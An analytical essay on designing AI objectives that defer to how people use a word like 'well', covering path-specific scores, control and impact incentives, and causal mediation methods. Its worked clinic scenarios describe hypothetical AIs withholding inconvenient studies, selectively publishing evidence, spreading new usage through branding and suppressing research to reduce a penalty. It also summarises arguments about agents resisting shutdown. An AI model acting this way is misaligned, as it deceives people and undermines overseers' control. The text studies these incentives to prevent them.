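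Suppose a survey of usage wrongly reports a revision one year in ten. In that year, an AI with re-fixed usage would run the pain clinic and help 50 patients by people's real standard instead of 60. Asking more people, or asking them again a week later, would prevent most such errors.

It would not help with the participants who came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what matters, or they may have got tired of weighing eight features at once. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a considered change and ignore one due to fatigue, but that the two can't be told apart using data on people's choices. They leave open whether the AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else.

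A forecast has the same problem. If the forecaster learns from past surveys that answers drift towards fewer features, it will predict more drift and score the AI against that prediction, whether or not anyone would endorse the result. More generally, a baseline filters out changes that the AI causes, but legitimacy depends on whether people had good reasons for the change. None of the four baselines uses Jackman's distinction between changes made for good reasons and changes like that of "zipper". Publicity by a drug company would count in all of them except frozen usage, provided it came before the decision or the designer expected it.

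### The choice of default policy

A forecast also depends on what the AI would do by default. Suppose the clinic AI routinely publishes statistics on its patients, including how many are in pain. The chance of revision this year would be 0.2 if the AI were switched off and 0.5 if it continued as usual.

With "switched off" as the default, treating scores 57 and the pain clinic 53, so the AI treats. With "continue as usual" as the default, treating scores 52.5 and the pain clinic 57.5, so the AI runs the pain clinic. The two defaults differ in whether they count the revision that the statistics might prompt.

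Carroll and colleagues analyse an objective of this kind, which they call natural shifts reward. It judges each action by the reward functions the person would have had if the AI had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ determines the person's reward function $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. If $\theta$ stands for the standard people apply to "well", the formula gives the forecasting AI's scores, where $p$ is the probability that people adopt the revised standard if the AI does nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that the work of Farquhar and colleagues implicitly uses a similar objective.

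They admit that it can be hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice. This is a serious problem for goals defined by usage if most people already talk to AIs every day, because nobody can observe how the language would develop without AIs.

Their main criticism is that the objective gives up on the AI helping people improve their preferences beyond how these would have developed anyway. Preferences can develop badly without the AI's influence, and beneficial influence may be the main reason to build some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. They also find that the objective can leave some incentives for harmful influence.

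Giving up this kind of improvement matters little for a clinic AI that only treats patients, because doctors and researchers can revise the concept without the AI's help. It matters much more if the AI does medical research, since the AI may then be the only one with the evidence that would change people's minds.

### Evidence that only the AI has

Suppose the AI has completed a study of chronic pain, and nobody else is likely to produce a similar one. If it publishes the study, there is a 0.8 chance that people will adopt the revised usage. If it doesn't, usage will stay as it is. Publishing takes staff time and reduces the number of well patients by one.

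With usage protected, the score is calculated from present usage whether or not the AI publishes. Treating patients scores 60 without publication and 59 with it, so the AI doesn't publish the study. Publishing would mean treating one fewer patient and would add nothing to the score, though the AI has no incentive to prevent the revision itself.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should govern an AI's influence on people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as fixed. They hold that changes in what people value should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, and that many people consider this legitimate.

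This proposal doesn't require a designer to know which standard for "well" is best. A designer may know that a change came about through evidence without knowing how to rank the standards before and after it. In the causal diagram, the designer could restore the path through evidence, $A \to E \to Z \to U$, while still cutting the arrow from publicity to usage. The AI would then get credit for changes in usage that result from its publications.

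The table shows the scores with usage protected and with the evidence path open. The last column changes one assumption, that the pain clinic would help 55 patients by the revised standard instead of 65.

| Action | Usage protected | Evidence path open, revised count 65 | Evidence path open, revised count 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, withhold study | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Treat, publish | 59 | 47 | 47 |
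| Pain clinic, withhold study | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pain clinic, publish | 49 | 61 | 53 |

With the evidence path open and a revised count of 65, publishing and running the pain clinic scores $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 65 - 1 = 61$. This is higher than the 60 for withholding the study and treating, so the AI publishes. With a revised count of 55, publishing and running the clinic scores 53, so the AI withholds the study and treats. It publishes only if the revised count is above 63.75.

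The study is equally sound and persuasive in both cases. By the revised standard, the pain clinic does better than treatment even with the lower count (55 to 45), so people persuaded by the study would want the AI to switch. The AI withholds the study because the old standard allows a higher count.

Opening an honest channel therefore brings back an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on usage, and the AI can act on it without saying anything false. If it had two sound studies, one that would raise its score and one that would lower it, it would publish only the first, and people would base their usage on half the evidence.

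Armstrong and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour in a small grid world based on the child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Money for a banker is one square north and is worth 10, while a stethoscope for a doctor is one square south and is worth 1. Each move costs 0.1. The agent learns its reward function by visiting a parent, and until then it counts half of each reward.

In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", and it goes straight for the money without asking. It values this at $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, although the correct reward function gives it −0.1. In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walks to the mother and back before collecting the money, because only her answer makes the full reward count. It gets 9.5 this way, instead of the 9.9 for going directly to the money.

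Although these agents manage what they themselves learn and the clinic AI manages what other people learn, in both cases the standard depends on evidence that the agent controls. Armstrong and colleagues fixed the problem by scoring the agent on what it would have learned under a default policy of visiting the mother. The agent scored this way collected the stethoscope in the first version, for a reward of 0.9, and went directly to the money in the second.

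### A duty to disclose

A designer could instead keep usage protected and separately require the AI to publish every study that bears on the concept. The AI would publish the pain study and continue treating, for a score of 59. If people then revised their usage, re-fixing the baseline would lead the AI to run the pain clinic the following year. The AI would respond a year late, but it would have no reason to favor or oppose the revision.

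The duty is easier to enforce if usage is protected, because publishing the study then lowers the score by only one patient, and the penalty for withholding it only has to exceed that. If the evidence path is open and the revised count is 55, the penalty would have to exceed seven patients, because withholding scores 60 and the best plan that includes publishing scores 53.

An AI with a duty to publish can still choose which studies to carry out and how to word the results. Kanwal and Tran cite psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people prefer a medical treatment described by its survival rate to the same treatment described by its death rate. An AI that benefits from one standard could use these choices to influence usage even if it published all its studies. Under protected usage, it would gain nothing from that influence, but it would also have no reason to choose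 the clearest wording.

Someone also has to decide which studies are relevant to "well". If they go by what people currently take the word to cover, a study of pain may not seem relevant until people have revised their usage. Requiring the AI to publish all its medical research would avoid this problem, but it would take more staff time and result in many studies that few people would read.

### An honest default policy

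Another option is to forecast usage under a default policy of publishing everything, and score the AI by what people would probably think if they had read the study. The score for treating is then $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 45 = 48$. The pain clinic scores 62 if its revised count is 65, and 54 if it is 55. The AI runs the pain clinic in both cases, so it no longer favours the old standard just because that standard allows a higher count.

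The AI still doesn't publish the study, because its score already assumes that people have read it. Patients would see the AI neglect the test results they care about and wouldn't know why. The forecast would also be hard to check, since it predicts how people would react to something they have never seen. An honest default therefore works best with a duty to disclose, which would let people object if the forecast was wrong.

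### Usage as evidence

The incentive to withhold the study also changes if the AI aims at a real condition and usage is only evidence of it. Suppose the study makes the AI 80% sure that the revised standard describes this condition correctly. The AI would then expect 62 well patients from the pain clinic and 48 from treatment, even if nobody else read the study.

Suppose also that people who read the study always reach the right conclusion, and that the AI can wait for their reaction before it chooses. If it publishes, it can treat in the 20% of cases where the old standard was right and run the pain clinic otherwise. With a revised count of 65, this gives $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 65 - 1 = 63$, one more than running the pain clinic without publishing. With a revised count of 55, publishing gives 55 and not publishing gives 54. The AI publishes in both cases because it gains information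 whose value doesn't depend on which standard is easier to satisfy.

The AI loses this reason to publish once its confidence exceeds 90%. The information is then worth less than the one patient the AI must give up for it, so the AI would follow its own view of what "well" means and leave everyone else uninformed. Incentives to gather information can also lead to harm, as in Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The approach also requires a real condition to discover, and it is uncertain whether "well" refers to one.

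### Caring how people change their minds

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective, ParetoUD, which allows influence if it is unambiguously desirable. The AI's policy must score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

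In the clinic, this objective would not lead the AI to publish, because running the pain clinic without publishing gives more well patients by both standards (50 rather than 49 by present usage, and 65 rather than 64 by revised usage). Both standards count only well patients, so they place no value on people having learned something. Carroll and colleagues recognise this limitation in their model and suggest letting reward functions also evaluate the transition from one reward function to another. People could then prefer a standard they had reached after seeing all the evidence.

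In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related argument about AIs that might interfere with their own shutdown button. Elliott Thornley had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop it from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. Thorstad replies that this is unlikely to hold once a human has asked the agent to shut down, because an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would prefer complying with the request to resisting it, even if everything afterwards was the same.

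The argument carries over fairly naturally to usage. If people have asked to see any evidence about chronic pain, an AI that cares about their preferences would care whether the study is published or withheld. It would also object to the publicity campaign, whereas an AI with a path-specific objective would merely gain nothing from it.

Thornley defends the assumption of indifference by arguing that it would be hard to train agents to be averse to manipulating the button. Thorstad answers that this specific training is necessary only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That answer is less convincing when an AI's goal depends on how people use a concept, because the AI could obey every emphatic request to shut down and still withhold an awkward study about chronic pain. Withholding the study wouldn't be a catastrophe, and people can't ask for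 it if they don't know it exists.

Thorstad describes what an agent that cares about human preferences would do, but not how to build one. The designer would also have to specify what counts as respecting people's preferences about a word, and an influential AI could change how people understand "respect" too. Still, protecting usage would make the task easier, because the AI would publish the pain study if it cared even slightly more about informing people than about one additional patient.

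## Can effects along chosen paths be worked out from data?

A path-specific score for the clinic combines each action with the usage that would have occurred if the AI had carried on. So far this has been easy to calculate, because the structural functions were made up. A real designer has only records of what happened at various clinics under various actions.

### The mediation formula

Suppose a designer has records from 300 similar clinics, each with 100 patients and each in a different town. The designer randomly assigned each of the three actions to 100 clinics, and the results match the probabilities used so far.

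| Action | Clinics with strict usage | Average count there | Clinics with loose usage | Average count there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 90 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Treat | 90 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Publicity campaign | 10 | 40 | 90 | 70 |

Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, shows how to calculate the effect that bypasses an intermediate variable from records like these. If $a$ is the action, $\bar a$ the default, $z$ the usage and $U$ the count, the effect is

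$$\sum_z \big[\mathbb E(U \mid a, z) - \mathbb E(U \mid \bar a, z)\big]\, P(z \mid \bar a).$$

For each usage, the formula subtracts the average count under the default from the average count under the action, then weights the difference by how common that usage is under the default. For treatment, this gives $0.9 \times (60 - 40) + 0.1 \times (80 - 70) = 19$. For the campaign, both differences are zero. Adding the 43 for carrying on gives treatment a score of 62 and the campaign a score of 43, the same as before.

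The campaign's score doesn't depend on its success rate, but the designer needs data from some clinics where the campaign failed. Only ten clinics show what happens when the AI campaigns and usage stays strict. If the campaign always worked, there would be no such clinics, and the designer couldn't apply the formula.

Usage and the count must also have no unmeasured common cause. A nearby medical school, for example, might loosen people's usage and improve their health. Randomizing the actions doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't randomize usage. If the designer has recorded which towns have a medical school, Pearl's more general formulas can adjust for it.

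### Independence across worlds

The formula also assumes cross-world independence, which means that the count a clinic would have with treatment and a given usage is independent of the usage it would have if the AI carried on. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that this is hard to check because a test would have to run a clinic one way, restore everything to how it was, and run it again the other way. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure the assumption, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the independence assumptions used to work out such effects. The models that Farquhar and colleagues use automatically include cross-world independence because they require the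 chance factors of different variables to be independent.

The assumption holds in the original clinic because the action and the usage together determine the count. Andrews and Didelez give a hypothetical case where it fails. A gene slows older people's walking, unless a surgeon has replaced the knee, and also worsens scarring after surgery. The gene therefore links how fast people would walk without surgery to how good their lives would be with it. Yet walking speed and quality of life have no common cause among patients who have surgery, or among those who don't.

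In a clinic version, suppose a tenth of towns have a popular healer who teaches that coping is enough. If the AI carries on, usage becomes loose in exactly those towns. If the AI treats, the healer is busy persuading patients to refuse treatment, so treatment achieves nothing in those towns, and usage becomes loose in a random tenth of all towns. The treatment records show average counts of 58 with strict usage and 79 with loose usage, so the formula gives a score of 60.1. The correct score is 61, the weighted average of 60 in ordinary towns and 70 in towns with a healer. The error is small, but a larger trial would not reduce it.

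A designer who doubts the assumption can calculate bounds instead. Andrews and Didelez give a formula for variables with two values, which applies here if we ask whether a randomly chosen patient counts as well. The path-specific probability lies between

$$\sum_z \max\big(0,\ P(z \mid \bar a) + P(\text{well} \mid a, z) - 1\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_z \min\big(P(z \mid \bar a),\ P(\text{well} \mid a, z)\big).$$

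With the original records, treatment scores between 50 and 70 and the campaign between 30 and 50, so the designer can be sure, without any cross-world assumptions, that treatment is at least as good. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, show that bounds of this kind are valid but may be wider than necessary.

### The recanting witness

Suppose the AI can share its treatment data with local doctors, who may then publish a report. The report improves medical practice, which the designer wants to reward, but it also makes people use the concept more loosely. To score this action, the designer has to combine the medical practice that results from sharing with the usage that would have resulted if the AI had carried on without sharing. The designer may therefore have to treat the report as published when working out medical practice and as unpublished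 when working out usage.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable $R$ a recanting witness if the designer keeps a path from the action to $R$ and a path from $R$ to the outcome, but excludes another path from $R$ to the outcome. The name compares $R$ to a witness whose story changes from one path to another. They prove that experiments can determine the path-specific effect if there are no recanting witnesses and no unmeasured common causes, but that even a complete set of experiments on the variables cannot determine it if there is a recanting witness.

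"Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects" uses the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors give antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines affect survival. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if painkiller use stayed the same. They can't show this for antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, which makes it a witness.

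In the clinic example, suppose doctors publish a report in 60 of 100 towns if the AI shares its data and in 50 if it carries on. A report has the same effect on patients as treatment, raising the number who are symptom-free from 40 to 60 and lowering the number who are coping from 30 to 20. Very different sets of towns could produce these figures.

| What doctors in the town would do | Count with practice as if the AI shared and usage as if it carried on | Towns, case A | Towns, case B |
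|---|---|---|---|
| Publish either way | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Publish only if the AI shares data | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Publish only if the AI carries on | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| Never publish | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average count | | 62 | 66 |

Case B might arise if doctors in many towns lose interest in writing a report once the AI has done most of the work. No experiment can distinguish the cases, because each town either receives the data or doesn't. If hiring another nurse scores 64, sharing data is the worse choice in case A and the better choice in case B.

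Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but reverse its condition, saying that the effect can't be determined when there is *no* witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition as the original does. Farquhar and colleagues' example also fits the original, because the robust state after the first step affects both later rewards and later delicate states, which makes it a witness. Experiments alone therefore can't generally determine their objective beyond a single time step. In the clinic, patients' health is a witness if people relax their standard when they see many patients coping.

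The theorem covers what can be worked out from the graph alone, and knowing more about the functions can help. For example, if the AI's decision always settles whether a report appears, both values of the report are known. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as another exception. The two cases differ only because better practice adds 20 patients to the count under strict usage and 10 under loose usage. If it added 20 under both, the average would be 67 in both cases.

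### Ways round the obstacle

Avin and colleagues show that any path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. A designer could therefore cut the arrow from the AI's action to the report. Sharing data would then score 60, the same as carrying on, and the AI would get no credit for better medical practice. If the designer instead kept both paths from the report, sharing would score 64, but this would reward the AI for loosening usage. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) studies an effect of the first kind, which excludes every path through the witness, and uses proxy measurements to handle unmeasured common causes.

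The designer may be able to divide the action into parts. Breum and colleagues describe "separable" effects, where one component of a treatment acts only through the intermediate variable and another acts only in other ways. A trial with four groups can then test each component alone, both together and neither. The clinic AI might send doctors a technical guideline and the public a summary. If the guideline changes only practice and the summary changes only usage, sending the guideline alone shows the effect the designer wants to measure. This fails if doctors explain the guideline to their patients.

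A statistical substitute replaces the witness on one path with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the same distribution. For the clinic, this pairs one town's medical practice with another town's usage. The substitute gives 1.5 patients as the effect that sharing data has through better practice, but the true effect is 2 in case A and 6 in case B.

In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) simulated 320 settings in which a path could help some individuals and harm others. Depending on the scenario, the substitutes ranked the paths differently from the true effects in 15 to 56% of settings and had the wrong sign in 5 to 43%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which no data can reveal. The substitutes are guaranteed to be zero if a path affects nobody,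 so a designer could use them to look for an unwanted path, but should be wary of using them to choose between actions.

Farquhar and colleagues calculate their objective in simulation. A simulator can run the same town twice with the same chance factors and combine the results, so the witness poses no difficulty. But the programmer has to decide how each simulated town would respond to both actions. One programmer could build case A and another case B, and both simulators would match the results of every experiment.

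An inaccurate simulator doesn't necessarily bring back the incentive to change usage. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their approximations all remove this incentive, because the usage they assume doesn't depend on the AI's action. If the designer wrongly assumed that usage would be loose half the time by default, treatment would score 70 and the campaign 55. These scores would be wrong, but the AI would still gain nothing by campaigning.

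### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A simulator also needs a model of how people change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, learn one from records of what a recommender showed its users and what they chose. The users' preferences are unobserved, so the method assumes a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice for someone with given preferences. In their experiments, the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with how well it matches the user's preferences.

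A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. The choice model uses this estimate to predict the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices well. To forecast preferences under a new recommender, the method generates the items that recommender would show, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

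Many users' preferences will already have changed under the old recommender. For these users, a second network infers their initial preferences from their later choices, and the simulation then runs forward from those preferences with a different recommender. A designer would need something similar to forecast usage from the day the clinic AI started.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. After training on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, its estimates were almost as good as exact inference by a program that knew how preferences changed. They also used the learned model to train recommenders. They scored each recommender by adding up how well the items it recommended matched users' current preferences, their original ones and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

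| Recommender trained in the learned model | Score according to the learned model | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for engagement | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Also penalised for shifting preferences | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The learned model ranked the two correctly but overrated the more manipulative one by a factor of two. The direction of this error is worrying, though the result comes from a single simulated environment. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that real people are likely to change in more complicated ways.

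The method needs a choice model, because without one the same choices could reflect many different preferences. If the model is wrong, the network predicts choices less well, which gives the designer some warning. But predicting behaviour well isn't enough to determine how an individual would have responded to two different recommenders, so the recanting witness remains a problem.

### When a model learns the wrong cause

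A learned model can also misrepresent how the score depends on the protected variable. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates this with a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players and tries to maximise what the players spend. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that they lost because of the weapon, and buy it. To remove the AI's incentive to mislead players, the designer scores it by what players would buy if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

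Suppose a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword are equally good, and new players know this. Fighting an opponent with either sword teaches a player the same thing about how to use swords, but fighting one with the flashy sword also makes the player overrate that sword. If the AI predicts purchases using the player's original ranking of the swords, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

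If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, players who face the mace come to overrate it and also start learning how to use one. In the AI's data, a higher ranking for maces always comes with more knowledge of maces, and players with both buy the mace. The AI never sees a player who has learned about maces but kept the original ranking. It could conclude that either the ranking or the knowledge causes the purchase, since both explanations fit the data perfectly. If it concludes that the knowledge does, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps matching players against the mace.

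The same can happen at the clinic. Suppose usage becomes loose after every campaign and only then, and every campaign includes leaflets on living with symptoms. The records show counts of 40 for carrying on, 60 for treating and 70 for the campaign. A model in which loose usage accounts for the extra 30 patients gives the campaign a path-specific score of 40, while a model in which the leaflets account for them gives it 70. Under the second model the AI campaigns, because 70 is higher than the 60 for treating.

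More data might include a few exceptions, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these could be odd cases. For example, an artist might ignore the weapons' power and buy the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of all players on what this one did. Armstrong and Gorman expect that a learned model will tend to keep favouring manipulative actions or become unpredictable whenever the protected variable shares information with another cause of the score.

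In reply, the *Agent Incentives* team agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable can still influence it as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this distinction clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Armstrong seems to be right about this. A side effect would occur whether or not it raised the score, whereas the AI in the mace example chooses its opponent because of the money the changed ranking brings in. The graphical criterion still holds for the model the AI has learned, so the example doesn't refute it. There is no gain through rankings in that model, but only because the gain is assigned to the wrong path.

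Unlike the game company, a designer whose goal depends on a word can have assessors classify the same patients twice, once by each standard. If they find that 40 patients at a campaigning clinic are well by the strict standard and 70 by the loose one, the leaflets cannot explain the difference, because both counts cover the same patients. This works as long as usage affects the count only through classification. If it also affects who gets sick pay, and therefore who recovers, reclassifying the patients would miss that part of the effect.

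### Choosing the variables

All of these methods start from a causal graph. Farquhar and colleagues list finding one among the main practical difficulties, because it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. In the mobile game, a single arrow from the choice of opponent to spending would hide what the player learns about maces. Andrews and Didelez draw scarring as a separate variable between knee surgery and quality of life for a similar reason. With scarring in the graph, researchers can ask whether it also slows people's walking, which would make it a witness. Researchers can use an experiment to test an arrow between two variables, but only once someone has identified both variables.

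A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that their graph leaves out other ways for an opponent to affect spending, such as stealing all the player's possessions so that the player has to replace them. The commenter suggests protecting the player's knowledge as well as the rankings, which would deal with the mace. But each protected channel leaves the AI with fewer ways to do its job, and eventually it would be simpler to choose opponents at random. At the clinic, protecting what patients learn from leaflets would stop the AI from using the leaflets as a cover for the campaign, but the AI would also get no credit for teaching patients to manage their asthma.

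### Measuring usage

The designer also has to find out how people use the concept. Usage is partly psychological, and Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe. The most direct method is to ask people to classify invented patients, but this takes time and covers few people.

The doctors' everyday records are easier to collect, and a designer could interpret them with a choice model like the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use. But the records alone don't show whether a doctor calls coping patients "well" because of a loose standard or because the hospital needs beds. Suppose doctors with a strict standard mistakenly call a coping patient "well" 10% of the time, and doctors with a loose standard call one "well" 80% of the time. If one doctor in ten has a loose standard and a particular doctor calls three coping patients in a row "well",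 the probability that this doctor's standard is loose rises to 0.98. If a bed shortage leads strict doctors to call coping patients "well" 60% of the time to discharge them sooner, the same three records give a probability of only 0.21.

A designer could follow a whole community by looking for changes in how its members write. Computational linguists often use a language model to turn each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. They then compare the lists from two periods, and a large average difference suggests that the word's meaning has changed.

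This method can mistake a change of subject for a change of meaning. During an epidemic, people write "well" near "fever" and "isolation" much more often, even if they apply it to the same patients as before. The method can also miss the change that matters to the clinic. "She is well enough to go home" reads the same under the strict standard and the loose one, and only the patient's condition shows which standard the writer used. The method is better for signaling that a new survey may be needed than for providing a measurement to use in the score.

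The text may also include the AI's own writing. If the clinic AI drafts most of the leaflets and discharge letters in a town, a sample of local text mostly reflects how the AI uses "well". A score based on that sample would give the AI a reason to change its wording even if no doctor or patient adopted the change.

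## Can usage shift even when nothing rewards shifting it?

A path-specific objective stops the clinic AI from gaining from a change in usage, but the action that is best for patients may change usage anyway. Suppose the AI has a fourth option, a branded wellness programme in which patients get the usual treatment and also join a club called Living Well. The club's posters and badges describe every member who copes with their symptoms as "well". The club keeps one more patient on treatment, so 61 patients end up free of symptoms, 20 cope and 19 do neither. The posters spread the loose standard as effectively as the publicity campaign did.

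| Action | Count, strict usage | Count, loose usage | Chance of loose usage | Ordinary expected count | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 40 | 70 | 0.1 | 43 | 43 |
| Treat | 60 | 80 | 0.1 | 62 | 62 |
| Publicity campaign | 40 | 70 | 0.9 | 67 | 43 |
| Branded programme | 61 | 81 | 0.9 | 79 | 63 |

With default usage, the programme's path-specific score is $0.9 \times 61 + 0.1 \times 81 = 63$. This is one more than the score for treatment, so the AI runs the programme, and people will probably start to use "well" loosely. The AI gains nothing from that shift, because it would score 63 and make the same choice even if the posters persuaded nobody.

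The assessors, who apply whatever standard is current, would report 79 well patients on average, 17 more than for treatment. Only one of those 17 reflects better health. A manager comparing clinics by reported counts would conclude that the programme is very effective and copy it elsewhere.

### Impact incentives

Carey defines a type of incentive that covers this case. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable away from the values it would have under some baseline policy, whether or not the agent benefits from the move. For usage $Z$, an optimal policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi'$, the condition is

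$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(Z_\pi, Z_{\pi'})\big] > c,$$

where $\delta$ measures the distance between two values and $c$ is a threshold that the analyst picks. In the clinic, let the distance be 1 if the two usages differ and 0 if they are the same. Running the programme is the only optimal policy under the path-specific score. Compared with carrying on, it changes usage on rolls of the die from 2 to 9, so the expected distance is 0.8. On a roll of 1, the medical study makes usage loose either way.

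To show this incentive in a diagram, we have to draw usage twice. Actual usage $Z$ is what people in the town say, and default usage $\bar Z$ is what the designer puts into the score. The arrows are $A \to H \to U$, $\bar Z \to U$ and $A \to Z$. No path runs from the action $A$ through actual usage to the score $U$, which rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI). But Carey proves that a diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the variable and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. Actual usage and the score are both downstream of the action, so this diagram admits an impact incentive on actual usage.

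To prove this, first suppose the variable isn't downstream of the decision. Every policy then leaves it the same, so the distance is always zero. If no utility node is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. For the other direction, suppose the decision is 0 or 1 and both the variable and the utility equal it. The only optimal choice is then 1, so the variable always differs from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

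Any AI that can affect both its score and the way people talk meets this condition, however the designer calculates the score. To rule out an impact incentive on usage, the designer would have to remove the real influence that the arrow $A \to Z$ represents, not just delete the arrow from the scoring model. For example, the designer could prevent the AI from communicating with anyone whose usage matters, but an AI that has to explain treatments to patients couldn't do its job under that restriction.

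As with an ICI, the graph shows only that the incentive is possible. If the club made the clinic lose a patient instead of gaining one, the AI would choose ordinary treatment and leave usage unchanged.

### Penalising the shift

A designer can discourage the programme with an impact measure. Suppose the AI's score falls by $w$ times the difference between the chance of loose usage under its action and the chance if it had carried on. The programme raises that chance by 0.8, which lowers its score to $63 - 0.8w$. Treatment still scores 62, so the AI switches to treatment once $w$ exceeds 1.25.

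The weight $w$ is the number of well patients the designer would give up to prevent a change in usage that was otherwise certain to happen. The designer can set it without deciding whether the strict standard is better than the loose one, but must still decide how many well patients a stable vocabulary is worth. The right weight also depends on what options the AI finds. If the club helped five more patients than treatment instead of one, the weight would have to exceed 6.25 to keep the AI from choosing the club, and the designer might not want to prevent that choice.

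Even a very small weight is useful for breaking ties. Suppose the clinic could run the same club under a neutral name and keep the same 61 patients free of symptoms. The path-specific score alone would leave the AI indifferent between the two versions. Any positive weight would make it choose the neutral name.

The drawback, as with the earlier 30-point penalty, is that actual usage matters to the AI again, so it may suppress the medical study. If it runs the programme and also suppresses the study, usage is loose only on rolls from 2 to 9. The chance of loose usage then falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the penalty from $0.8w$ to $0.7w$. Doing both is the AI's best plan for any positive weight below about 1.43. At a weight of 1.3, for example, an AI that couldn't suppress the study would simply treat the patients, while one that could suppress it would do so and change people's usage with posters,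 even though the study might have changed usage for a good reason.

This happens because the penalty compares overall chances. A penalty that compared usage case by case would count the roll of 1 as a further departure, since usage would be strict where it should have been loose. The penalty would rise to $0.9w$, and the AI would no longer gain by suppressing the study. But a case-by-case comparison requires knowing what a town's usage would have been if the AI had acted differently, and a path-specific score faces the same difficulty. Carey points out that comparing probability distributions avoids this difficulty, because experiments can measure the distribution under each policy. In the clinic, however, the AI can reduce this easier-to-measure penalty by suppressing the study.

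A case-by-case penalty can still lead the AI to resist changes that other people make. Suppose a patients' association starts campaigning for the loose standard, and the designer's forecast of default usage left out the campaign. The AI can then reduce its expected penalty by opposing the association.

Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the designer is worried that the agent will deliberately manipulate a variable but accepts, or even welcomes, other drift. Impact measures suit cases where the designer has a clear specification of how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any departure from it. A designer who defers to usage doesn't normally have such a specification. An exception might be a drug trial, where "recovered" has to mean the same thing in the last month as in the first, no matter who wants to change it.

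Carey also mentions quantilisation, which keeps an AI's policy similar to a trusted one. A clinic AI tightly limited in this way would rarely run the branded programme unless the trusted policy already did so fairly often. It would also rarely use a new treatment that the trusted policy had overlooked.

### Drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues call effects like that of the branded programme "incentivized side-effects". In their example, the content that is most interesting to a user, judged by the user's present view of the world, is also radicalising. A recommender whose only objective was to interest this user would radicalise them. Farquhar and colleagues also observed drift without a control incentive in an experiment published in 2022, which used simulated users and small neural networks.

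Farquhar and colleagues adapted their simulation from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it sampled users, with loyal types appearing more often, and a recommender network chose an article for each. The user clicked with a probability that depended on how much that type of user liked that type of article. A click earned the recommender a reward of 1 and made that type of user more loyal. Users also became slightly more interested in whatever they were shown. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated it with 100 random seeds.

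They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a recommender may win loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. The ordinary version used users' actual preferences to score recommenders and decide which to copy, while the path-specific versions used baseline preferences that were frozen, set by an assumed rule, or forecast.

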